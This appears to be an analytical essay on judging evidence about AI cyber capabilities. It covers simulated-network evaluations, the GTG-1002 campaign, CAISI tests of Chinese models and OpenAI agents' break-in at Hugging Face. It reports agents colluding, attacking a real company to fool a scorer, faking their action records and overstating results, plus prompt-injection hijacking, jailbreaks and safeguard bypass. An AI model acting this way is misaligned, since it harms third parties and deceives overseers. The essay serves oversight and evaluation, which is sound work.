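UK AISI tested something closer to a real attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network called "The Last Ones", in which a model has to complete 32 steps, from looking around the network to taking it over. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. No model had finished it before, and the next best, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office network that leads to the controls, so the failure is weak evidence of whether it could attack the controls.

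In May UK AISI tested a later saved version, or checkpoint, of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. With only ten attempts each, two equally good versions with nine successes between them would still differ by three or more over a third of the time. The success on Cooling Tower, which no model had completed before, is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

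The two checkpoints also explain a public disagreement. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, noted on 30 April that anyone could already use GPT-5.5, which UK AISI had found comparable to Mythos. That comparison was a fair reading of the results, since each model had three successes. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) points out that some early comparisons used a weaker internal version of Mythos Preview than the one Glasswing's partners received. A reviewer assessing a claim that two models are equal should ask which versions the testers used.

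UK AISI acknowledged that its simulated networks had no active defenders and lacked security tools that real companies often have. Mythos Preview faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms, and it started with access to the network, which a real attacker would first have to gain. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI couldn't say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. The results therefore support the capability link only for weak targets.

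The scores could be too low or too high. The model was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens, so an attacker who could pay for more tokens might do better. But the AI Security Institute reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations. If a model reaches the goal by a shortcut that exists only in the test, its score overstates what it could do elsewhere.

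### Whether other models could find the same flaws

Withholding Mythos Preview would achieve little if attackers could find the same flaws with a model they already had. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, examined this question of marginal risk separately for exploiting flaws and for finding them.

The evidence of a jump in exploit capability is strong. Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploitation, into an index. It estimated that Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: three to thirteen months) and that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (one to five).

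Epoch AI was unsure what to conclude about the ability to find flaws. In May, 21 large organisations published 262% more serious vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, which would probably have turned up more flaws even with the same tools. Mozilla's 271 fixes have the same weakness as evidence. They were more than ten times what it had found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version, but that ratio doesn't account for how much harder Mozilla looked the second time.

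A start-up called AISLE claims that even some small open models, which anybody can download, recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Epoch AI takes this as some evidence that earlier models were already good at finding flaws. But the comparison with Mythos Preview is fair only if the small models faced the same task. Anthropic ran its model about a thousand times on the operating system OpenBSD, for just under $20,000 in total, and found a 27-year-old flaw and several dozen other problems. The run that found the old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues stress that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A model that is shown the right piece of code skips most of that search. A fair test would give the small model the whole program and the same budget, without hints. It would also count false alarms, because a model that calls all code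 faulty will flag every real flaw.

The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, provided a harder test for Mythos Preview. Other AI tools had reportedly already searched curl's code. Only one of Mythos Preview's five findings was a vulnerability, and it was minor. Curl's lead maintainer said he saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is only one project, and an unusually well-inspected one, but the result suggests that the earlier tools had left little to find.

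The closest comparison on an equal budget is an Anthropic experiment that allowed one attempt per point of entry. Mythos Preview caused a little over twice as many minor crashes as Opus 4.6, and took complete control of ten programs where Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic designed and ran the experiment itself, but the results agree with Epoch AI's finding of a clear advance in exploitation and a smaller or uncertain one in discovery. They also fit the reason Anthropic later gave for its caution. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) says the company was most worried about the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks. Schneier says it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. He may be nearly right about that, but the warning could still be justified by the model's ability to exploit the vulnerabilities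 it finds.

A restriction also has to last long enough for defenders to prepare. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. With the same lag, attackers would have gained a free equivalent of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though a model so far ahead of the trend may take longer to match. Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start, but the volunteers who maintain open-source software could use only a small part of it. By early November, they had patched about one in eight of the flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

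### OpenAI's rating of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI reached a similar point four months later. Reuters reported that on 7 August 2026 the company said it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra would reach "Critical", the highest level of cyber capability in its safety policy. On 1 September it announced that Astra had reached that level. The uncertainty had given way to a positive finding in 25 days, while a similar question in biology had remained open for over a year. One reason is that a company can test cyber capability by letting a model attack software on the company's own computers.

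OpenAI based the rating partly on two demonstrations. In one, Astra built an attack that ran commands when a web browser opened a file, escaping the browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer. In the other, it combined several flaws in an operating system hardened against attack to get from an ordinary account to full control. Neither demonstration shows how often the model succeeds or what each success costs.

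Outside evidence is mixed. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, which gives a model descriptions of 41 known flaws in a browser component and so tests its ability to exploit flaws, not discover them. A Plushcap summary of the article adds that independent evaluators found Astra stronger than its predecessor but unable to compromise fully hardened targets in certain tests. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's demonstrations, since a model can break one hardened system and fail on another. But OpenAI's stated concern is attacks on hardened systems, so a regulator should ask how many such systems OpenAI tested and how many withstood the attacks.

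OpenAI began releasing Astra two days after the announcement. According to Axios, it limited the full cyber functions to a small group of testers. This addresses the danger of malicious use. OpenAI also identifies the danger of the model itself taking unauthorised actions, which vetting users does little to prevent.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) investigated this danger in simulations and reported on 28 September that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack tampers with a component that many other programs rely on. A rate measured in simulations is a poor guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use, but the danger also exists outside simulations. AISI's *Incident Report* disclosed that AI agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations without permission.

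OpenAI says that Astra is less likely overall to break security and safety rules than its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol. Both findings may be correct, because a model could break fewer rules in total and still commit one serious kind of violation more often. A regulator who cares about supply-chain attacks should ask for the rate of those attacks, since an overall average can hide it.

### How the authorities used the evidence

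UK AISI tested the models, while the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's cyber defence authority, advised businesses. Alongside its April results, AISI recommended regular security updates, strict access controls, and thorough logs, and referred organisations to an NCSC scheme that covers these basics. The NCSC later published advice on using AI models to find vulnerabilities.

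Three successes in ten attempts on an undefended network were enough evidence for that advice, because the measures cost little and would be worth taking even if Mythos Preview were half as capable. To justify a ban, a government would also need evidence about defended networks and rival models, so the export order of June 2026 needed a stronger case than the British advice did.

Sector regulators can get evidence from sources other than the developer without building a laboratory. JPMorganChase had the model and could try it on its own systems, so a financial supervisor could ask the bank what flaws it found, how serious they were and whether older tools had missed them. The bank's interests could also shape its answer, but they differ from Anthropic's.

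### Marketing, regulation and the developer's motives

Schneier calls Project Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that many journalists repeated Anthropic's claims uncritically. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already made a broader accusation in October 2025, that Anthropic was using fear to obtain regulation that would favour it. The AI scientist Yann LeCun made a similar charge the following month.

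The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview is only modest evidence that Anthropic believed its own warning. Anthropic's defenders argue that a company which only wanted publicity would have sold the model, and withholding it did cost Anthropic revenue, particularly once OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale in April. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. The $100 million was in credits for Anthropic's own product, which presumably cost the company less than their face value. Partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens once the credits ran out, and by June Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5, to the public. It might also have delayed a general release for other reasons, such as a shortage of computers to run the model on.

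The regulatory version of the accusation is harder to test. In June the US government restricted Anthropic's own models, and a company is unlikely to lobby for that kind of regulation. But a lobbying plan can fail, so the outcome is not enough to establish what Anthropic intended.

Sceptics also point out that the release of GPT-5.5 did not lead to a cyber catastrophe. This is only weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because GPT-5.5 matched only the weaker version of Mythos Preview and had safeguards. Those safeguards were imperfect, and The Decoder reports that UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5.

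The better reply to the sceptics is that outsiders confirmed part of the warning. UK AISI's simulations and Epoch AI's index support the claim about exploitation. Anthropic's motives, whatever they were, cannot have changed how many of the 32 steps the model completed on UK AISI's network.

A developer's interests matter for claims that nobody has checked. Suppose a company would announce a leap in hacking ability 90% of the time if its model had made one, and 60% of the time if it had not, because the publicity is valuable either way. A reviewer who thought there was a 50% chance of a leap should move only to 60% on hearing the announcement. Now suppose the model would complete an outside laboratory's attack simulation 80% of the time if there had been a leap, and 10% of the time if there had not. If the laboratory reports that the model completed it, the reviewer should move from 60% to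 about 92%. Suspicion of the developer is a reason to discount the announcement but not the laboratory's result.

Regulators can also use a company's interests to decide where to look for errors. A company that wants its model to seem powerful has little reason to double-check a severity rating that is too high, and outside reviewers found the largest exaggeration in Anthropic's severity ratings. OpenAI benefits if regulators believe that Astra breaks fewer rules than its predecessor, so regulators should ask for the test results behind that reassuring claim, just as they would for an alarming one.

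## Reports of real attacks: the GTG-1002 campaign and the Hugging Face break-in

Regulators tend to treat a real attack as stronger evidence than a test. It is stronger in one respect, because the target is real and may fight back, unlike UK AISI's simulated networks. But nobody designs an attack as an experiment, and usually only the attacker, the victim and the company whose model the attacker used have good records of it. Their reports therefore need independent checking, like any other security claim.

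### GTG-1002

On 13 November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had disrupted a spying operation run through Claude Code, its coding tool. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which the company labels GTG-1002. The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic says it confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

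In its online summary, Anthropic attributes the campaign to the group with "high confidence". The full report states the attribution as fact. Neither gives the evidence for it, which might be servers known from earlier attacks, the choice of targets or a tip from an intelligence agency. A reviewer would weigh each differently. Anthropic notified the authorities but names no government that has confirmed the attribution. Readers of the report have only Anthropic's word for it, though a regulator could ask its own country's intelligence service.

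Anthropic says the model did 80 to 90% of the work. It cites the pace, volume and pattern of requests but does not explain what it counted. The full report applies the figure to "tactical" work, but the summary applies it to the whole campaign. The difference matters because people chose the targets, built the software that directed the model, and approved the main steps, making perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign. In one of Anthropic's examples, the model worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human share of the time was probably 3 or 4%. That share could be far higher if it included the time people spent building the software, which Anthropic does not estimate.

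A day after publication, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack in its summary from "thousands of requests per second" to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second". Anthropic deserves credit for marking and dating the change, but the new rate is probably hundreds of times lower. Ordinary scanning software also sends several requests a second, so the corrected figure supports the claim that the attack was automated but is weak evidence that the model was making the decisions.

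The number of successes is also uncertain because Claude, according to Anthropic, frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made them up, for example by claiming to have obtained login details that did not work. Anthropic can see only how people use Claude, so its records would contain the model's false claims of success as well as the true ones. The company does not explain how it told them apart or say whether the victims confirmed the intrusions.

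Security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical indicators. These are traces, such as the addresses of an attacker's servers or the hashes of its files, that other defenders can look for on their own networks. Matches at several organisations would have corroborated the report. Anthropic did not explain the omission. There may have been little to publish, because the group relied mostly on common open-source tools. A company can also have good reasons to withhold indicators, since publishing them tells the attackers which servers to abandon and may identify victims, reveal how the company detects misuse or disrupt a criminal investigation. A regulator could still see the evidence in confidence.

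The report is most credible about the failure of Anthropic's own product, which the company had little reason to invent. A regulator can treat it as fairly good evidence that the attackers bypassed Claude's safeguards by posing as security testers. Anthropic's wider conclusion, that the barriers to sophisticated attacks "have dropped substantially", is less well supported. Anthropic generalises from one campaign and its own model, and does not address what the same group could have done with a rival model or with conventional software. Because it sells AI, it also has a commercial interest in recommending AI for cyber defence.

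### Who disclosed the Hugging Face break-in

In the second case, the victim was the first to report the attack. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI system had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and credentials. The company had logged more than 17,000 events, brought in outside forensic specialists and informed law enforcement, but it did not yet know which model was responsible.

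OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged unusual activity on its internal systems, and on 20 July the two companies compared their evidence. OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, and Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its investigation. On 21 July OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged that its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, had carried out the attack. OpenAI had been running them with reduced safeguards on a hacking test called ExploitGym.

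This match is better evidence than anything in the GTG-1002 report. Two companies with different interests held separate records that pointed to the same event. Hugging Face had also gathered its evidence before it knew that OpenAI was involved, so it had no reason to shape it for or against OpenAI.

Hugging Face published a technical timeline on 29 July. On 26 August OpenAI released its full report, and METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, released theirs. OpenAI's account had changed since July, when the company said that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally". The August report says that the alert came three days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and that nobody at OpenAI connected the two at first.

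OpenAI also disclosed that it had missed earlier signs. Staff had traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run on 27 June, and the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI shut down the affected installation and resumed its cyber tests two days later. These details, like Anthropic's admission about its safeguards, are credible because they reflect badly on the company that supplied them.

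### What METR and Redwood could see

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR employees and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from seven agreed questions and had about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' written reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits.

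The investigators could not run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, and it limited them to thirty verbatim excerpts of the models' reasoning. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. METR also admits that its wish not to discourage developers from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

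The investigators at first had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied a second set of 1,196, chosen more systematically, some of which overlapped with the first. METR then picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript each one came from. It concluded that the agents in its collection accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. This is a good test of whether a company has left something out, although here OpenAI had supplied both the messages and the transcripts.

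METR found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had communicated on an improvised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The investigation's main weakness is that three people could not read so much material in six days, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. METR caught the model making mistakes and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. Hugging Face's evidence does not depend on OpenAI's models. The company analysed its own logs with the open model GLM-5.2, because the commercial models it tried first had refused to process the attack data.

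### Where the accounts differ

The August reports give different reasons for the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to the test. METR found that they had worked out how to produce the answers days earlier, but believed an automated scorer would also check their method, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's view, which is closer to OpenAI's, that the agent was trying to cheat and thought the company might host the solutions. METR's account deserves more weight because METR had the agents' written reasoning, while Hugging Face had to infer the motive from their actions. The motive affects the remedy, since moving the solutions out of reach would do little to stop agents that are trying to deceive the scorer.

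OpenAI and METR also differ on whether the agents managed to falsify records. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its collection, in which agents had faked part of the record of their actions. These were small and obvious tests, and METR could not rule out subtler ones. Both statements can be true only if OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record from the one METR received. A regulator should ask OpenAI which record its graders and monitors use, because any later investigation would depend on it.

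OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that required a combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. METR did not examine whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, but OpenAI's own evidence makes the description doubtful. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, so potentially impossible tasks were common. OpenAI had trained the unreleased model to be persistent, and its agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The combination may still be rare outside such tests, but OpenAI had created most of the conditions for it in its own testing.

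### What a regulator should request

When the evidence for an incident comes from a single company, as with GTG-1002, a regulator should ask for these items in confidence:

- the grounds for the attribution, including which other culprits the company considered
- the technical indicators, so that the national cyber agency can compare them with its own records
- the names of the victims, so that the regulator can ask them whether the intrusion happened and what they lost
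- the definition and calculation behind each published percentage
- the original logs, so that an outside analyst can recount a sample.

If the company refuses all of these, the regulator can still use the report as a reason to investigate or to warn possible targets, but should not restrict another company's model because of it.

When outsiders have already investigated, the regulator should first read the terms of their access to learn what they did not examine. METR's terms excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage and the planned repairs, and METR did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI claims that its models can become over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. This claim rests on OpenAI's own preliminary experiments, so a regulator should have somebody else repeat them.

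According to The Decoder, METR thinks a thorough investigation needs the ability to run every model involved and reproduce its behaviour, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar incidents. OpenAI provided the interviews and most of the transcripts. Locking away the unreleased model was a sensible precaution, but a regulator could require supervised access to it. The regulator should also obtain the exact instructions that OpenAI gave the agents, rather than rely on a paraphrase. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that OpenAI left them out of its report. METR says the instructions made clear that the agents should use only one specified method.

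Some officials have already asked OpenAI for more information than it volunteered. CyberScoop reports that 15 state attorneys general wrote to the company in August, and that Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena.

### How much one incident says about frequency

A single confirmed incident refutes a claim that something cannot happen. The Hugging Face break-in showed that AI agents can get into the production systems of a real company with working defences. But it involved reduced safeguards and no hostile person, so we can infer little from it about whether a criminal could do the same with the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol. GTG-1002 is more relevant to that question because the attackers used a product on general sale, but the evidence for it is weaker.

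Neither case shows how common such attacks are. If exactly one break-in of a certain kind occurs in a year, the 95% confidence interval for the underlying rate runs from about one every forty years to between five and six a year, assuming that incidents are independent and the rate is steady. The number of agents does not narrow this range much, because the 700 that attacked Hugging Face had shared ideas and given one another tasks, so they are closer to one observation than to 700.

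The share of agents that joined the attack also depends on which agents are counted. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and at most about 3.5% of them joined. Among the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined. A company could quote the first figure to reassure a regulator, and a critic could quote the second.

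Counts of reported incidents also depend on how hard people look for them. OpenAI did not notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face as it happened, and a victim with poorer monitoring might not have noticed either. Malpedia, an online catalogue of malware research, lists 37 GTG-style labels under Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026. Misuse could be growing, Anthropic could be getting better at finding it, or both. A rival that reports no cases may have safer models or may not be looking, and nobody can monitor an open model that attackers run on their own computers. Before comparing developers, a regulator should ask each one how much use it monitors, how it searches for misuse and how many suspected cases it investigated.

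## A government evaluator on foreign models: CAISI's assessments of DeepSeek and Kimi

The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai release open-weight models, so a tester can download and test them without the developer's permission or help, which METR needed at OpenAI. But the tester may have its own interests. CAISI, which has evaluated these companies' models since 2025, is part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to stay ahead.

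### The DeepSeek evaluation of September 2025

CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), including public ones and others that CAISI had built privately with universities and federal agencies. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that CAISI ran the DeepSeek models' weights locally instead of using the developer's online service.

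The capability gap was widest in software engineering and hacking. On Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, V3.1 solved 40% of the tasks and GPT-5 solved 74%.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could hijack an agent by planting instructions in material it reads, such as an email. R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, was on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow such instructions. In one simulated test, R1 tried to send out the user's two-factor login codes in 37% of cases, compared with 4% for the American models. Under a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

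For political content, CAISI counted how often a model repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party (CCP) narratives. The DeepSeek models did so four times as often as the American ones. The underlying rates were low. Ticong reports 5% in English and 12% in Chinese for V3.1, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models. Someone who asks V3.1 questions in English would therefore notice a much smaller difference than they might expect from the ratio.

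### From a test score to a national threat

When NIST announced these measurements, it warned that the weaknesses may put application developers, consumers and US national security at risk. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, went further and said that the results show why relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Neither claim follows from the measurements alone.

The risk to users depends on how they use the model. Hijacking is a real danger to a company whose agent reads incoming email and can act on it, even if the company runs the model on its own servers, because a hijacked agent can still send out passwords. A company that uses the same model only to summarise its own files, with no internet connection, faces little risk.

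In a jailbreak, the user is usually the attacker, so the danger falls on other people. The 94% figure is a poor measure of this danger because someone who runs an open-weight model, including OpenAI's gpt-oss, can remove its safeguards anyway. The figure is more useful to a business that wants to offer the public a chatbot built on DeepSeek.

None of these tests examined where users' data goes. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *DeepSeek Unmasked* calls DeepSeek a "profound threat", partly because its app sends data to China. Those transfers may be a good reason to keep the app off government phones, but the concern doesn't apply to a copy of the model running on an American company's server.

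To support Lutnick's claim about foreign AI in general, a reviewer would need evidence that the models' weaknesses come from their origin or that the Chinese state exploits them. There is some evidence for political content, since the Washington Times (2025) reports that a 2023 Chinese directive requires developers to teach their models "core socialist values". For hijacking, less investment in safety training would explain the scores just as well as origin. CAISI's later results also count against origin as the explanation, because in 2026 none of the publicly available hijacking attacks it tried worked on GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

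### The later evaluations

CAISI published four more assessments of Chinese models between December 2025 and July 2026, the last jointly with UK AISI. The table gives the main results from each.

| Model | How the testers ran it | Capability | Hijacking and safeguards | Political content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI), December 2025 | Same methodology as for DeepSeek in 2025 | 40% on Cybench (GPT-5: 74%) | Not reported | Agreed with about 26% of CCP talking points in Chinese, 7% in English |
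| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | Downloaded weights | About 8 months behind the best US models | Not reported | Not reported |
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai), July 2026 | Downloaded weights | Similar to GPT-5.2, released 6 months earlier | No public hijacking attack worked; never refused to develop exploits | Not reported |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot AI), July 2026 | Before the planned release of its weights | 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack (best US models: 28.5) | Safeguards did not stop it attempting attacks | Not reported |

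CAISI warns that the political scores for Kimi K2 Thinking are not comparable with those in the DeepSeek report, because it had expanded the question set. CAISI's summary is less favorable to Kimi than its test results are. It describes the model as only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. But Kimi scored 50.5% on CVE-Bench, another hacking test, compared with 36.7% for V3.1, and it beat GPT-5 on one of the two mathematics tests.

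CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields and combined the results using a method borrowed from school examinations. The method gives each model an ability score and each task a difficulty score, and the chance of success depends on the difference between the two. Each additional 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. CAISI found that V4 Pro matched GPT-5, an American model released about eight months earlier.

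DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with models only two months old. CAISI attributes the difference to tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two whose tasks are not public. On SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test, V4 Pro scored 74% against 81% for GPT-5.5. On PortBench, a private one, it scored 44% against 78%. OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.4 mini scored close to V4 Pro on both tests, with 73% and 41%. The gap with GPT-5.5 is therefore probably wider on PortBench because that test is better at separating strong models from middling ones, not because DeepSeek trained V4 Pro on the public tasks.

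CAISI tested Kimi K3 under worse conditions. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared four days before Moonshot AI's deadline for releasing the weights, and the two institutes say the way the model was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on any of the 41 browser flaws in ExploitBench, while the best models did so on an average of 20. However, Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated company network, in one of ten attempts.

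### What the critics get right

Hartford attacks the 2025 report in detail in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, calling it a "political hit piece". He builds uncensored open models, so he is not neutral either.

Hartford complains that CAISI did not compare DeepSeek with other open models, such as Meta's Llama. This is partly wrong, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, an open-weight model, but that comparison supports his wider point. In the scores that CAISI later published alongside Kimi's, V3.1 beats gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks and loses only on the two hacking tests. NIST's statement that DeepSeek lags behind American models is therefore true of the best American models but not of gpt-oss, the one that people could download. For hijacking and jailbreaks, the announcement gives only an average for the American models. A reviewer should ask for gpt-oss's own scores, which would help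 show whether the weakness is specific to DeepSeek or common among open models.

His complaint about secret benchmarks is harder to settle. If CAISI published the tasks, developers could train on them, and the scores would no longer be a reliable measure of ability. But while the tasks stay secret, nobody outside CAISI can tell whether a task is faulty or a marking scheme is unfair. CAISI could let a body independent of the US government inspect the private tasks in confidence.

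Critics also point to the policy behind the report. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models, and CAISI's assigned tasks include looking for "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' AI. Hartford objects that CAISI never tested American models for American bias. Its results can show that DeepSeek repeats more Chinese state narratives than American models do, but not that it is more politically slanted overall. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) also notes that CAISI had not tested V3.2, which DeepSeek released the same week as the report.

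Hartford goes too far when he concludes that the danger is purely political. He invites readers to run the weights at home and confirm that their computers send no data anywhere. That test would address a claim that the weights contain spyware, which he says the report gives no evidence for, but not the finding on hijacking, which concerns agents that have email and other tools.

### What supports the measurements

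Anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek weights and repeat the public tests. CAISI's work on hijacking also began with an American model. NIST describes early experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet that used AgentDojo, an open-source testing framework from ETH Zurich.

Other testers had already found similar weaknesses. Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek* quotes researchers at Cisco, a networking company, who found that DeepSeek failed to block any harmful prompts. The security firm Promptfoo reported in January 2025 that DeepSeek was vulnerable to jailbreaks and gave propaganda answers to sensitive questions. Both companies sell security products and may gain from alarming results, but they don't share the Commerce Department's reasons for favouring American models.

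CAISI has also published results that don't suit the US government. In 2025 it reported that an American model did the same work as DeepSeek's best for 35% less, but in 2026 it found DeepSeek's V4 Pro cheaper than the most cost-competitive American model on five of seven benchmarks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) concludes that GLM-5.2 was probably the world's most capable open-weight model at release, and probably more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. But the report also found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often than the American models did.

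The size of the gap between the two countries remains in dispute. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasts CAISI's chart, which shows a growing American lead, with an index from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, which shows a roughly constant one. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, and V4 Pro nearly matches the best models in mathematics but is far behind them in hacking. Different weights would give a different gap, so both charts could be right.

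### The British comparison

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, is a useful check on CAISI's assessments because UK AISI set its own tasks. It estimates that the leading open models trail by four to seven months, based on two kinds of test. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro about as well as Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. On The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older.

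The range of four to seven months understates how far DeepSeek lags. On The Last Ones, V4 Pro did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best hacking models even when it was new. UK AISI considers the simulated networks weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance.

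CAISI separately matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to Opus 4.6, the same model that UK AISI had matched it to on the short tasks. The two institutes are partners, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected evaluators, but they used different tasks. UK AISI put V4 Pro five months behind on the short tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind overall. These estimates don't conflict, because CAISI's covers four fields besides hacking.

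UK AISI warns readers not to draw conclusions about other capabilities from its cyber results, and Kimi K3 shows why. In July, UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind the leaders at hacking. That same month, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world for general ability, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Applying the four-to-seven-month lag to biological weapons would therefore be a guess.

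UK AISI also found that the gap, which had been six to ten months for most of 2025, had narrowed, and it used the result to urge defenders to prepare quickly. It also listed benefits of open models, including privacy and low cost. One long attack run cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with V4 Pro. Whether to restrict a particular open model depends on its marginal risk, which neither institute set out to measure.

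### When to trust an interested government

If a Chinese and an American model were equally good and each won ten of twenty tests, an agency that published only the ten the Chinese model lost would report accurate numbers but mislead readers into thinking the American model was better. A reviewer should therefore worry more about who chose CAISI's tests and who decided what to publish than about whether CAISI invented a score.

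CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before it saw V4 Pro's results. That is the right safeguard against choosing convenient tests, and it would be stronger if CAISI published a dated list before each evaluation. CAISI also reported favourable findings on V4 Pro's cost and GLM-5.2's resistance to hijacking, which is evidence that it doesn't suppress everything that reflects well on China.

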